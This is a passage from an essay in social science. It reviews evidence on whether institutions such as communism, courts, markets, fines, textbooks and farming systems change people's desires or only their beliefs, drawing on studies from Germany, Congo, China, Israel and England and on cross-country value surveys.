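These differences existed even among counties that touched the future border, where the blue-collar share was 7.3 percentage points higher on the eastern side. People in a region that gave left-wing parties 41 per cent of its votes in 1924 might well have wanted more from the state in 1997 even without communism.

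About a fifth of East Germany's population also left for the West between 1945 and 1961, when the Berlin Wall closed the last easy route. To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of 100 East Germans and half of 250 West Germans want state provision. Twenty East Germans, only five of whom want it, then move west. In the East, 45 of the remaining 80 people want state provision, or 56 per cent. In the West, 130 of 270 do, or 48 per cent. A gap of 8 points has opened although nobody has changed their mind. That is about half the gap the survey found in 1997, but the example assumes that the people who left were only half as likely as other Germans to want state provision, and that their children shared their views. In surveys from 1991 to 2004, people who had left the East before 1961 did favour a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West.

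Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated the point about migration. They argued that if the gap came only from who left and who stayed, it should have persisted for each individual after 1990, but people's answers changed. This is a good reply if the question is whether institutions affect preferences at all, but strictly it is evidence about the Western system that East Germans joined in 1990, not the communist one they had left.

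Defenders of the original result also point out that the gap is wider among people who had lived longer under communism. This supports the result, but less than it seems to, because the oldest East Germans had also grown up in the East before the war, when it was already more left-wing than the West.

Becker and colleagues did not conclude that communism had no effect. They put more trust in comparisons within East Germany, such as Alexandra Avdeenko's comparison of people who lived near the border with the West and people who lived further away. The regime forced whole villages near the border to move and subjected residents to frequent checks. Before 1933 the Communists had done better in elections there than in the rest of the future East Germany, but after reunification their successor party did worse. Older loyalties would have produced the opposite result, so they can't explain this.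 Communism may therefore have taught East Germans in general to rely on the state while turning those it treated worst against the party that had ruled them.

### The Kuba Kingdom and the Lele

East Germans seem to have come to want what their institutions provided. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) studied a state that may instead have weakened the standards of conduct its courts enforced.

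In the 1620s an outsider named Shyaam overthrew a local chief in Central Africa and united the surrounding villages as the Kuba Kingdom. The kingdom had taxes, a police force, and courts with juries and several levels of appeal. It expanded until it reached large rivers on three sides. The Lele lived across one of these rivers, the Kasai. They had migrated to the region with the central Kuba, spoke a related language and claimed the same mythical ancestor, but they never formed a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas wrote that nobody in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey.

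The researchers tested people in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom, so that everyone in the study lived under the same authorities. Comparing people in their home villages would have mixed the effect of upbringing with the effect of the authorities they live under now. The full sample had 499 people, including 80 Kuba, but the comparison that best fits the history has only 105 people (61 central Kuba and 44 Lele).

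Each participant sat alone in a tent with a die and thirty banknotes, together worth two or three days' wages. The die had three black sides and three white ones. Before each roll, the participant silently decided which colour stood for herself and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. If her own colour came up, she put a note in her own envelope. Otherwise, she put it in the other party's. She could cheat by changing her mind after the roll, and nobody could prove it. But if everyone played honestly, about half the money should go to the other party, so the researchers could measure cheating in a group.

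The Lele gave the other party an average of about 977 of the 3,000 Congolese francs, and the central Kuba gave about 836. Both amounts are well below half, which would be 1,500, so both groups evidently cheated. The Kuba kept between one and two more of the thirty notes than the Lele did, on average. After the researchers allowed for age, sex and year of testing, the difference was 165 francs, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from about 26 to 304.

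The second test was a version of the ultimatum game in which participants divided real banknotes in private and could pocket some. Ten per cent of the Kuba (eight people) stole money, compared with 3.8 per cent of everyone else (sixteen people).

Lowes and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. In a dictator game, where participants chose how much to give away, the Kuba gave about as much as other people, so they were not just less generous. The Kuba also trusted foreign researchers about as much as others did, and did not understand the rules any better. Results were similar among people who had lived in Kananga all their lives.

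Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring a value. Nobody in the tent had reason to fear punishment, so beliefs about the police should not have mattered. Both groups presumably wanted the money, but the rule restrained the Kuba less. However, people may cheat more readily if they assume everyone else in the tent cheats too, and the researchers did not report what participants assumed.

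### Why parents might teach honesty less

Lowes and colleagues found that good courts made people less honest, whereas the sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people came to follow rules from inner conviction as European states grew. Lowes and colleagues explain their result with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents decide how much effort to spend teaching their children to dislike cheating. The parents care about how their children behave, not about what the children feel.

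Suppose having a child who always deals honestly is worth 10 units to a parent, and teaching her to be honest takes 3 units of effort. Without courts, an untaught child deals honestly half the time, so teaching her gains the parent 5 units, which is more than the effort it takes. With good courts, fear of punishment makes the untaught child deal honestly nine times out of ten. Teaching her then gains only 1 unit, so the parent doesn't do it. The kingdom stays orderly, but fewer people mind cheating. Each generation judges its children by its own standards, so parents who don't mind cheating have even less reason to teach their children to mind it. The change becomes visible when their descendants have a chance to cheat that no court can detect.

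Tabellini's model does not predict this result for every effective state. If the state mainly polices dealings between distant strangers, parents in the model put more effort into teaching honesty. Lowes and colleagues thought this case was less relevant to life inside the kingdom.

To test the explanation, they asked participants which of eleven qualities children should learn at home. Four concerned following rules and treating others well: obedience, responsibility, tolerance and unselfishness. On average, the central Kuba were 16 percentage points less likely than the Lele to choose a given one of these, after adjustment for age, sex and year. For imagination, independence, self-expression and determination, the average difference was 7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

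This fits the model only loosely. Both differences are estimated imprecisely, so the data don't firmly establish that the Kuba value rule-following less while valuing other qualities about as much. The survey also recorded what people consider important, not how they raise their children. The respondents lived in a modern city, long after the kingdom set up its courts. They may value obedience less because their parents did, even if that attitude began for some reason other than the courts.

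If Tabellini's model is right, institutions don't shape desires only by rewarding them. Parents in the model respond to strict courts by relying on them instead of teaching their children to value rules, whereas the reward account predicts that strict courts would produce people who love rules. Each parent weighs the advantages and disadvantages alone, yet the institution changes the values of the whole population. The explanation therefore satisfies methodological individualism without taking anyone's values as given.

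### How many cases there really are

Studies that trace present attitudes to the distant past face a statistical criticism closely related to Galton's problem. Neighbouring places share soil, trade and language, so most things researchers measure vary gradually from place to place. Two features that vary this way will often match by chance.

Suppose ten northern villages had a royal court in 1600 and are more trusting today than ten southern villages that had none. If the villages within each region copy one another, there are only two independent cases, and the north would have had about a 50% chance of being more trusting even if the court had no effect.

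Critics can test a result by replacing the historical variable with invented numbers that are similar for neighbouring places but otherwise random. If the invented numbers predict present attitudes about as well as the historical variable did, the original correlation is weak evidence that history had any effect.

Researchers who defend this kind of work reply that a good study compares close neighbours with the same ancestry, checks rival explanations and tests a mechanism, as well as matching two maps. Lowes and colleagues did all of this. One stretch of the kingdom's border moved over time, and leaving out villages near that stretch made the estimates slightly larger. The land on the two sides suited maize and cassava about equally well. The ancestral villages of the central Kuba were much more likely than those of the Lele to be near a colonial railway, but the gap in cheating remained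 when the researchers controlled for this.

These checks make particular rival explanations less likely, but the evidence still comes from one kingdom. All 105 people in the main comparison come from the two sides of one river. Almost four centuries passed between Shyaam's reign and the experiments in Kananga, and other events in that time could have made one side more willing to cheat. Lowes and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single state with many institutions, and can't say whether courts, taxes, property rights or prosperity made the difference. They call for similar work on other states.

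The German study has the same limitation, because it covers only one border and one dictatorship. But the objection by Becker and colleagues also depends on persistence, because the voting patterns of 1924 are a problem for the study only if regional attitudes can survive a world war and three changes of regime. If they can, there is more reason to believe that 45 years of communism had a lasting effect.

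### Rice farms, wheat farms and new textbooks

Two studies from China measure the effects of an event after years or decades rather than centuries. In the first, the institution is a way of farming. Paddy rice needs a lot of labour and irrigation shared between neighbours, so farmers have to coordinate, whereas a family can grow wheat largely by itself. According to the rice theory of culture, this is why people in rice-growing regions are less individualistic and more loyal to their own group. Marginal Revolution's *Cultivating Minds* (2024) notes that such differences exist both around the world and within China, and asks whether they come from rice or from genes, history or chance.

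*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) studies people who did not choose which farm to join. The Chinese government sent them to two state farms that were very similar, except that one grew rice and the other wheat. It did not hold a lottery, but it also did not match people to crops according to their characters. The farms date from the 1950s, according to *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat*, a post about the research. If the two groups began alike, any difference between them has arisen since then.

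In one test, farmers drew themselves and their friends as circles, and the researchers compared the size of each farmer's own circle with the average size of the others. In another, farmers imagined a business deal in which a friend lies and costs them money, and said how they would respond. The rice farmers scored lower on individualism and higher on loyalty to friends.

The government decided who farmed which crop, which answers the objection that individualists chose wheat. But there were only two farms, so the effect of a better manager or a bitter past feud at one of them might look like an effect of the crop.

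The drawings are also weak evidence about desire. A person can draw herself small out of modesty, or because she has seen other people do it. The question about the friend is more informative, since it concerns how she thinks she should treat someone who has wronged her. But a rice farmer who needs her neighbours' help with the irrigation next spring has a practical reason to forgive them, whatever she values. To separate values from practical need, researchers could test people who have left the farms and no longer depend on anyone there, much as Lowes and colleagues tested people who lived away from their ancestral villages.

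People probably learn ways of thinking outside their families too. *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?*, a post on later research, reports that newcomers came to think more like the locals over time. They could not have learned this from their parents. The post suggests that they may have been fitting in with the people around them, which would also explain how regional differences survive among people who have never planted rice.

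Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new school curriculum explicitly meant to shape young people's ideology. Provinces adopted it in different years, so *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) could separate the effect of the textbooks from differences between provinces and between age groups. Suppose that in one province, trust in officials, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 58 between the last class with the old books and the first class with the new ones. Over the same period, it rises from 50 to 53 in a province that has not yet switched. Something other than the textbooks presumably caused the 3-point rise, so we would attribute the other 5 points to the textbooks.

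Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views of democracy and political participation. These were broadly the changes the government had wanted. The evidence on behaviour was mixed.

The method depends on the provinces having no other reason to diverge just when the textbooks arrived. The choice of students is also a problem, because the reform changed the university entrance examination as well, and Peking University admits only students who did extremely well in it. These students had learned the approved answers better than almost anyone and might have repeated them in a survey. The new examination may also have favoured applicants who found those answers easy to accept, in which case it changed who was admitted as well as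 what they thought. A survey of ordinary school leavers would better show how the textbooks affected most pupils.

Most of the attitudes that changed are also closer to beliefs than to desires. A student who comes to trust officials has changed her mind about how they behave, and one who grows sceptical of markets may still want prosperity just as much but expect markets to deliver less of it. Views on democracy are harder to classify. A student may come to value elections less in themselves, or she may only think they produce worse governments than she had thought. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to ask whether she would still want elections if governments with and without them performed equally well.

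## Experiments that change people's circumstances

Experimenters, like the researchers who studied the Chinese textbooks, find it hard to tell a new desire from a new belief. They can randomly assign who pays a fine or who owns shares, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed from the start. But random assignment doesn't show what changed in the people who got the fine or the shares. They may have responded to an incentive, learned something, or come to want something else.

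An office starts paying its staff to cycle to work, and a woman who used to drive now cycles every day. She may do it only for the money. She may have tried it for the money and found that the ride takes twenty minutes, not the hour she had feared, in which case she wanted a quick journey all along. Or she may have come to love cycling. To find out, the office could stop paying her, and someone could also check whether she cycles on holiday, when the payment never applied.

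| What changed | After the payment stops | On holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Her incentive | She drives again | No change |
| Her belief about the journey | She still cycles to work | No change |
| Her desire to cycle | She still cycles to work | She cycles there too |

Stopping the payment separates the effect of incentives from everything else, but it can't separate beliefs from desires, because she will still know how long the ride takes. Whether she cycles on holiday, where the length of her commute is irrelevant, is more informative. But she may also have learned that she is fitter than she thought, and she would still believe that on holiday. Experimenters who want to rule out beliefs therefore have to measure them. A change that fades may still have been a change of desire, since she might have loved cycling for a month and then tired of it.

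### A fine for late parents

In 1998, private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents were late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals at ten of these centres for four weeks. They then had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The fine was a little under $3, less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled it without explanation.

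| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First weeks of the fine (5–8) | Rest of the fine (9–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

During the twelve weeks of the fine, late arrivals averaged 16.4 per centre, about twice as many as before. The fine made lateness more expensive, so the financial incentive cannot explain why parents came late more often. They also did not return to their earlier punctuality when the fine ended. The fine may have made them care less about the teachers' time.

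Gneezy and Rustichini gave an explanation in which no parent's desires change. The contract with the centre gave the closing time but specified no penalty for missing it, so parents had to guess what would happen. Suppose a father would pay 20 shekels to be able to come late. He thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the owner will respond by expelling his child, which he would pay 5,000 shekels to avoid. The expected cost of coming late is 50 shekels, so he comes on time. Then the owner announces a fine of 10 shekels. He infers that this is the worst she will do, and he starts coming late. When she drops the fine, he still believes she is mild, so he keeps coming late and no longer has to pay.

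This explanation fits the numbers well, including the slow rise in lateness in the first weeks, when parents may have been testing how much the owners would tolerate. The formal version has two kinds of owner, one who can expel children and one who can only fine parents. Parents who cannot tell which kind they have keep their lateness just low enough that neither kind would bother to act.

Their other explanation is better known, and Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call it intuitively powerful in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, and people don't take advantage of a favour. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, and people buy as much as suits them. By this reasoning, her time should have become a favour again when the fine ended. It did not, so Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further rule, "once a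 commodity, always a commodity." They admitted that needing three rules to explain three facts was not ideal, and concluded that they could not refute either explanation with their data.

The information explanation needs fewer assumptions, though nobody asked the parents what they had been afraid of. Even if the other explanation is right, the parents may still have cared about the teachers. A father may be as considerate as before but no longer think he is imposing on anyone, much as the Orma were generous in a game they took for a village collection. If the fine had made parents less considerate, they might also have begun to impose on teachers in ways it didn't cover, such as dropping children off before opening time. Gneezy and Rustichini counted only late pickups, so their data don't show whether this happened.

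### When payment weakens another motive

Economists call it *crowding out* when paying people to do something weakens another reason they had for doing it. Gneezy and Rustichini found an example in another experiment. Every participant received 60 shekels for turning up and then tried to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. The experimenters offered three groups a further 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, and did not mention further payment to a fourth group. The group offered 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one offered nothing extra.

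The offer of a small payment made participants try less, so it must have weakened a reason they already had for trying. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that participants who heard no mention of money saw the questions as something they owed the experimenters, who had paid them to come. In their view, the offer turned the questions into piecework at a very low rate. But participants could also have concluded from the small payment that the experimenters didn't much care about correct answers.

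Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed such experiments and found that payment can also strengthen people's other motives, though less often. They distinguished two ways payment can affect those motives. It may change how people see the current situation, or it may change the motives they bring to later situations, after the payment has stopped. Only the second is a lasting change in what people want, and an experiment that ends when the participants collect their money can't detect it.

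### Bargaining over a mouse

Critics of markets have long suspected that buying and selling make people less moral. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested this with surplus research mice that laboratories would otherwise have killed. Participants watched a video of mice slowly suffocating in gas. In one condition, each participant then chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. The experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that participants saved.

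In another condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Here 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with the 46 per cent of people who took the €10 when deciding alone. In a third condition, with many buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 per cent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. The price of a mouse's life also fell sharply in this larger market.

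Falk and Szech repeated the comparison with coupons instead of mice and found little difference between people who traded and people who decided alone. So trading does not simply make people accept less for whatever they have.

Luetge and Rusch responded to the experiment in *Science*, where it had appeared, with *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013). They objected that real markets work under laws, which largely determine how much harm traders do. They also asked which other institution would have saved more mice, which the experiment does not show. Falk and Szech replied that they were only studying what trade does to third parties, not questioning market economies as such. They named three things that might have influenced the traders: each could see that others were selling, a buyer and a seller could share the guilt, and in a market with many traders, each could think that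 someone else would make the deal if he refused.

None of these explanations requires a trader to care less about mice than he did before the session. He may have come to believe that refusing to sell wouldn't save the mouse, or he may see others selling and conclude that it is more acceptable than he had thought. Falk and Szech did not test whether any change lasted beyond the session. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) made this criticism of their claim that markets "erode" moral values, because "erode" suggests lasting damage.

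### One round or ten

A more basic problem with the experiment went unnoticed for some years. The people who decided alone made one choice, while the traders went through ten rounds of bargaining. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price he accepted in any round, so he had ten chances to be counted as willing to kill a mouse. A seller with a 10 per cent chance of giving way in each round has a 65 per cent chance of giving way at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

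In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the two differences. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity that pays for operations on leprosy patients in India. In a separate group of 62 students, 61 expected most people to call taking the money socially inappropriate. Some participants decided alone and others bargained in pairs. In each condition, some did one round and others did ten. The table shows the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

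| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Bartling and colleagues came close to Falk and Szech's result when they made the same comparison, between people who decided alone once (41 per cent) and people who bargained ten times (75 per cent). When both groups had the same number of rounds, bargaining made no clear difference. The researchers counted the choices of about a hundred people in each group, so they could have missed an effect of ten percentage points, but very probably not one as large as the 26 points Falk and Szech found.

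So the effect of repetition did not come only from how the researchers counted. Even when they classified people by their median price, which one weak moment barely changes, 57 per cent would give up the donation after ten rounds, compared with 41 or 42 per cent after one. Yet the share who were willing stayed about level from the first round to the last, so people were not growing more callous. Among those who decided alone ten times, Bartling and colleagues found that about 40 per cent gave the same answer every time, and these people were no readier to take the money than people who chose only once. The rest changed their answers between rounds, but in their most generous round they also resembled the people who chose once.

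Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who have been good in an earlier round, or expect to be good in a later one, feel free to take the money in the current one. Falk and Szech's results with coupons don't contradict this, because people don't need to feel virtuous before giving up a coupon. Another possibility is that each choice felt less important, because everyone knew that only one round in ten would count.

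The participants in Zurich did not trade in a large market, where it is easiest to think that someone else will make the deal anyway. Bartling and colleagues accept that markets may affect morals in other ways. But the mouse experiment is no longer good evidence that brief bargaining makes people care less about others.

### Shares and votes in Israel

Experimenters outside the laboratory can change people's circumstances for longer and then see what they do in ordinary life. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, did this with 1,345 Jewish Israelis in the weeks before the March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 1,036 to receive shares worth $50 or $100, or vouchers to buy shares, and the other 309 to a control group. The shares tracked the prices of Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indices. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell a tenth of their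 holding, and anyone who made no decision lost that tenth.

After the election, 30.9 per cent of the shares group said they had voted for left-wing parties, compared with 24.8 per cent of the control group. In Israel, the left mainly means parties that favour peace talks with the Palestinians. Right-wing parties received 31.2 per cent in the shares group and 35.8 per cent in the control group, a gap that chance could more easily have produced. The shares group includes people who turned the shares down, so willingness to invest does not explain the difference.

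People who guess what a researcher hopes to find may give that answer to please the researcher. Jha and Shayo therefore asked about politics in surveys that seemed unrelated to the investment study. When they asked the investors what researchers might learn from the study, one mentioned the election and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so someone who owns shares has a financial reason to vote for them. Jha and Shayo made a third of the investors cash in their holdings the weekend before the vote. These people still moved to the left at least as much as those who held shares on election day. If money had been the reason, they should have voted like the control group. A year later, Jha and Shayo asked 943 of the original participants how they would vote. People in the shares group were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose the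 left and about 3 points less likely to choose the right.

So the incentive did not explain the effect, and the effect lasted. These voters' preferences had changed in the sense that they ranked the parties differently and were readier to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem. But people also rank parties by what they expect them to bring about, so the change may partly reflect new expectations rather than new desires. Investors, particularly those new to the stock market, came to expect more economic benefit for Israel from a peace agreement, though not for themselves. They were also slightly more likely to call the economy the country's main issue, but that difference could be due to chance. Jha and Shayo calculate that these two changes account for about 30 per cent of the effect on support for peace. The figure is rough, because people who had come to favour peace for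 some other reason may then have convinced themselves that it would bring prosperity.

In the control group, people who disliked taking risks were less willing than others to make concessions for peace. Among those who received shares, the cautious moved most towards concessions. The simplest explanation is that they disliked risk as much as before but had come to see the existing situation as the risky one. Stigler and Becker could accept this explanation, since it involves a change in beliefs but not in desires.

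The change was also narrow. Views on economic policy hardly moved, and if anything moved to the right. Participants with shares became more willing to see Arab parties in government, but Jha and Shayo found no clear change in how they felt about Israeli Arabs socially or in business. People who held Palestinian shares changed their votes about as much as people who held Israeli ones. If owning a stake in Palestinian companies had made people warm to Palestinians, the Palestinian shares would probably have had a larger effect. However, those shares did worse on the market and their owners took less interest in them, which may have reduced their effect.

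### Investors in England

Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, studied values more directly. They gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks, with several versions of the offer. In an earlier version of the paper, Margalit and Shayo (2017) reported that 62 per cent of the participants had never owned shares. Investing in shares moved participants' views to the right on fairness, on redistribution and on whether success comes from merit or luck. It also made them more favourable to privatising national insurance.

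Shares moved voters to the left in Israel and to the right in this study, but the results don't conflict, because left and right mean different things in the two countries. Both studies asked how far the government should look after people, and on that question investors in both countries moved to the right. In Israel the shift was small and appeared mainly in a question about who is responsible for the poor.

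When people's views on fairness shift, part of the change may be in their beliefs about why people succeed rather than in their values. A belief of this kind helped to explain why East Germans wanted more from the state. An investor who has picked a winning share may overrate the role of merit in general and then oppose redistribution, while still holding the same view that people should keep what they have earned. To find out whether her standard of fairness had changed, researchers would have to describe two people to her, say that one of them owed everything to luck, and ask what each deserved. Every participant would then be judging the same facts, so any remaining difference in their answers would have to come from their standards.

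### A mentor for a year

Adults enter an experiment with most of their habits already formed. Dewey would have expected children's habits to be less fixed. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) studied several hundred primary-school children in Germany. They randomly chose some children from poorer homes to have a mentor for one year. The mentors were volunteers, mostly students, who met the child regularly to cook, play or go on outings. The researchers used questionnaires and games with real rewards to measure how willing the children were to share, trust others and behave considerately.

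Before the programme, children from poorer homes scored lower on these measures than children from better-off homes. Mentoring closed the gap, and the difference between children with and without mentors remained two years after the programme ended.

Of the field studies here, this one comes closest to showing that new circumstances changed a desire. The mentor had gone, so the children were not sharing to please the mentor. They also shared in games the mentor had never played with them, which a belief about one situation would not explain. But they may have learned that adults like to see sharing, and still remembered this two years later. A harder test would measure sharing that no adult could observe, as in the tents in Kananga.

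The study shows that spending time with a mentor for a year can make a child more considerate, which supports Dewey's account of how other people's responses give direction to a child's impulses. But a mentor is a person, not an institution, so the study isn't evidence of how schools or markets affect the children who grow up with them.

### Short experiments and long upbringings

An experiment that fails to change adults' values is weak evidence that their culture did not form those values, because how hard a habit is to change now reveals little about how it arose. An adult may still speak Finnish with an English accent after six weeks of lessons, even though that accent was also learned. An experiment that succeeds shows that adults remain open to influence, but not that the same influence made them what they were before the experiment.

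We also can't estimate the effect of seventy years by multiplying the effect of seven weeks. In Israel, $100 worth of shares had hardly more effect than $50 worth, and clear effects had appeared after four weeks. Perhaps these voters quickly learned most of what they could from the shares.

Experimenters also usually change circumstances for a few people and leave everyone around them alone. This makes the comparison clean, but it removes much of what a custom is. The Israeli investors went home to families and friends who owned no new shares and whose opinions had not changed. In Bowles's account, people copy a trait partly because it is common, and an experiment on scattered individuals doesn't change which traits are common. If a whole town had received shares, its people might have changed more, because they would have heard the new opinions from neighbours, or less, because they could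 have talked each other out of them.

People's backgrounds also affect how they respond. In Israel, the shares had no detectable effect on the votes of settlers in the West Bank. Chen and Reinhart (2025), in *Markets and morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions, including a tournament in which workers compete with one another for pay. In poor countries, the tournament made workers more inclined to believe that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, especially when the acts affected outsiders. This result runs against the expectation that competition corrupts people. It also means that testing the tournament in only one country could have given a misleading picture of what tournaments do in general.

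Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022), in *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities?*, planned an experiment closer to how people encounter institutions in ordinary life. A local organisation offers villagers around Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a weekly motorbike taxi ride to the city's largest market, and a lottery determines how the scheme spreads. The villagers trade their own goods and decide for themselves what to buy and sell and whom to trust. But the adults grew up before the taxis came, so the researchers would have to return and study the children to learn how a market forms desires in the first place.

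## Surveys and twin studies: how much variation is cultural

A fine or a textbook can change what people do even if customs don't account for most of the differences between people. In surveys, most of the variation in values and preferences is between people in the same country, and researchers who compare twins attribute much of it to genes and little to the home. These findings seem to count against the view that custom gives desires their content, since we might then expect people who live under the same customs to want much the same things.

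### The share that lies between countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured six traits in 80,000 people from 76 countries. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, and repeated the question with different amounts to find the point at which each person would wait. To measure altruism, they asked how much of a windfall each person would donate. The researchers scaled the sums to household incomes in each country. They chose these questions because the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

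They then divided the variance of each trait, which is the average squared distance from the mean, into two parts. The variance between countries measures how far countries' averages are from the world average, and the variance within countries measures how far people are from their own country's average.

*between-country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)*

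If the two variances are 1 and 9, the share is 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. The real figures were close to this. The last column of the table shows what they would be if half the measured variation were error.

| Trait | Between-country share | Share if half the variation is error |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 25% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 24% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | 18% |
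| Trust | 8.2% | 16% |
| Willingness to punish or take revenge | 7.0% | 14% |

People who misunderstand a question or answer carelessly add to the variation between individuals, but their errors mostly cancel out in the average of a thousand people, so they hardly affect the variation between countries. Such errors therefore make the between-country share too small. When researchers ask the same people this kind of question twice, the answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, so nearly half of the variation may be error. Even so, Falk and colleagues were confident that the true between-country share is no more than half. A mistake that affects a whole country, such as a translation that makes revenge sound noble, would instead make the share too large.

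Even if only 10 per cent of the variance is between countries, national averages can differ more than one might expect from so small a share. If the variance is 1 between countries and 9 within them, the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 1 and 3. If one country is one between-country standard deviation above the world average and another is one below, their averages differ by 2 units, or two thirds of a within-country standard deviation. A person picked at random from the higher-scoring country would then score higher than a person picked at random from the other about 68 per cent of the time.

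The gap between the two countries is proportionally wider at the extremes. If the trait follows a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people in the lower country score at least 6 units above that country's average, compared with 9.1 per cent of people in the higher country. If the trait is readiness to take revenge, the higher country has about four times the share of very vengeful people. Differences between countries accounted for less of the variation in willingness to punish or take revenge than in any other trait in the survey, yet armed conflicts were more frequent in countries where people were on average more willing. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since living through a war may make people vengeful.

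A country is also a poor stand-in for a culture. Comparisons between countries include the effects of income and climate, and they treat differences between regions, classes and religions within a country as variation between individuals. Falk and colleagues found that country, age, sex and self-rated skill at mathematics together accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in returning favours and 17 per cent of the variation in patience. When they used regions instead of countries, the figures rose to 22 and 21 per cent. Some of that rise would occur by chance, because there are many more regions than countries.

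### The same ranking almost everywhere

People in different countries also tend to rank the same values highest. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) asked people to rate several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers sorted the values into ten types and compared samples of adults from 13 countries. On average, benevolence (which includes honesty, loyalty and helpfulness) came first, followed by self-direction and universalism (which includes equality and social justice). Power, which includes wealth, came last, just below tradition.

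A correlation of 1 would mean that a country's ten ratings rose and fell exactly in step with the average of the others. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for teachers from 56 countries and 0.91 for students from 54. If Benedict's Kwakiutl chiefs prized rank as much as she claimed, they were very unusual on this evidence.

But countries can agree on the order and still differ in how much each value matters. Suppose people in one country rate benevolence 6, security 5 and power 2, while people in another rate them 5, 4.5 and 3. The correlation is exactly 1, although people in the second country care more about power and less about benevolence. Schwartz and Bardi found that the average ratings of teachers and students had a correlation of 0.93, yet the groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types. Teachers gave more weight to security, tradition and conformity,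 for example, and students gave more to achievement and pleasure.

The black African samples were the main exception. They put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, and they were much more like one another than like the rest of the world. Some of this difference may be measurement error, because respondents in a few of these samples did not clearly distinguish several types of value. Rating abstract words on a numerical scale is also an unfamiliar task for many people. No sample represented peoples like the Hadza or the Machiguenga.

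The agreement doesn't show that people hold these values without learning them, which weakens it as evidence against the influence of culture. Schwartz and Bardi suggested that most people resist values that clash with human nature, and that adults everywhere teach children the values a group needs to survive. Members of a group that doesn't teach loyalty and honesty will spend much of their time in conflict. On this explanation, which they call tentative, people everywhere value benevolence partly because every society has to teach it.

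Countries might also agree because they have copied one another, as Galton warned. Schwartz and Bardi checked whether countries resembled their neighbours more than they resembled the world average, and found that outside Africa they hardly did. This is good evidence against copying within regions, but the test can't detect an influence that has reached every region. Schooling could be one such influence, since teachers and students everywhere have spent years in schools, which are much more alike around the world than the customs they replaced.

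Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three sets of surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. They found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only values about conformity varied as we would expect if each culture had its own shared outlook.

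Fischer and Schwartz also considered whether differences between countries are hidden because people compare themselves with their neighbours when they rate their values. A woman in a very obedient society may rate obedience as only fairly important to her, because everyone she knows cares about it more. They concluded that this habit could not explain their results. Their evidence is strong against the view that each society has its own scheme of values, but weaker against Dewey, because people who agree that loyalty matters may still have learned to be loyal to different things, such as a clan or an employer.

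### What variance shares cannot measure

A desire that everyone has learned equally strongly adds nothing to the variance. Suppose that by 2100 every adult on earth wants to own a phone to the same degree. That desire would not vary within or between countries, even though nobody could have wanted a phone in 1800. To see how institutions shaped the desire, we would have to compare people across time or find a society without phones.

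The same is true if an institution moves everyone by the same amount. If schools everywhere made every pupil one unit more patient, the variances would still be 1 and 9, and the between-country share would still be 10 per cent.

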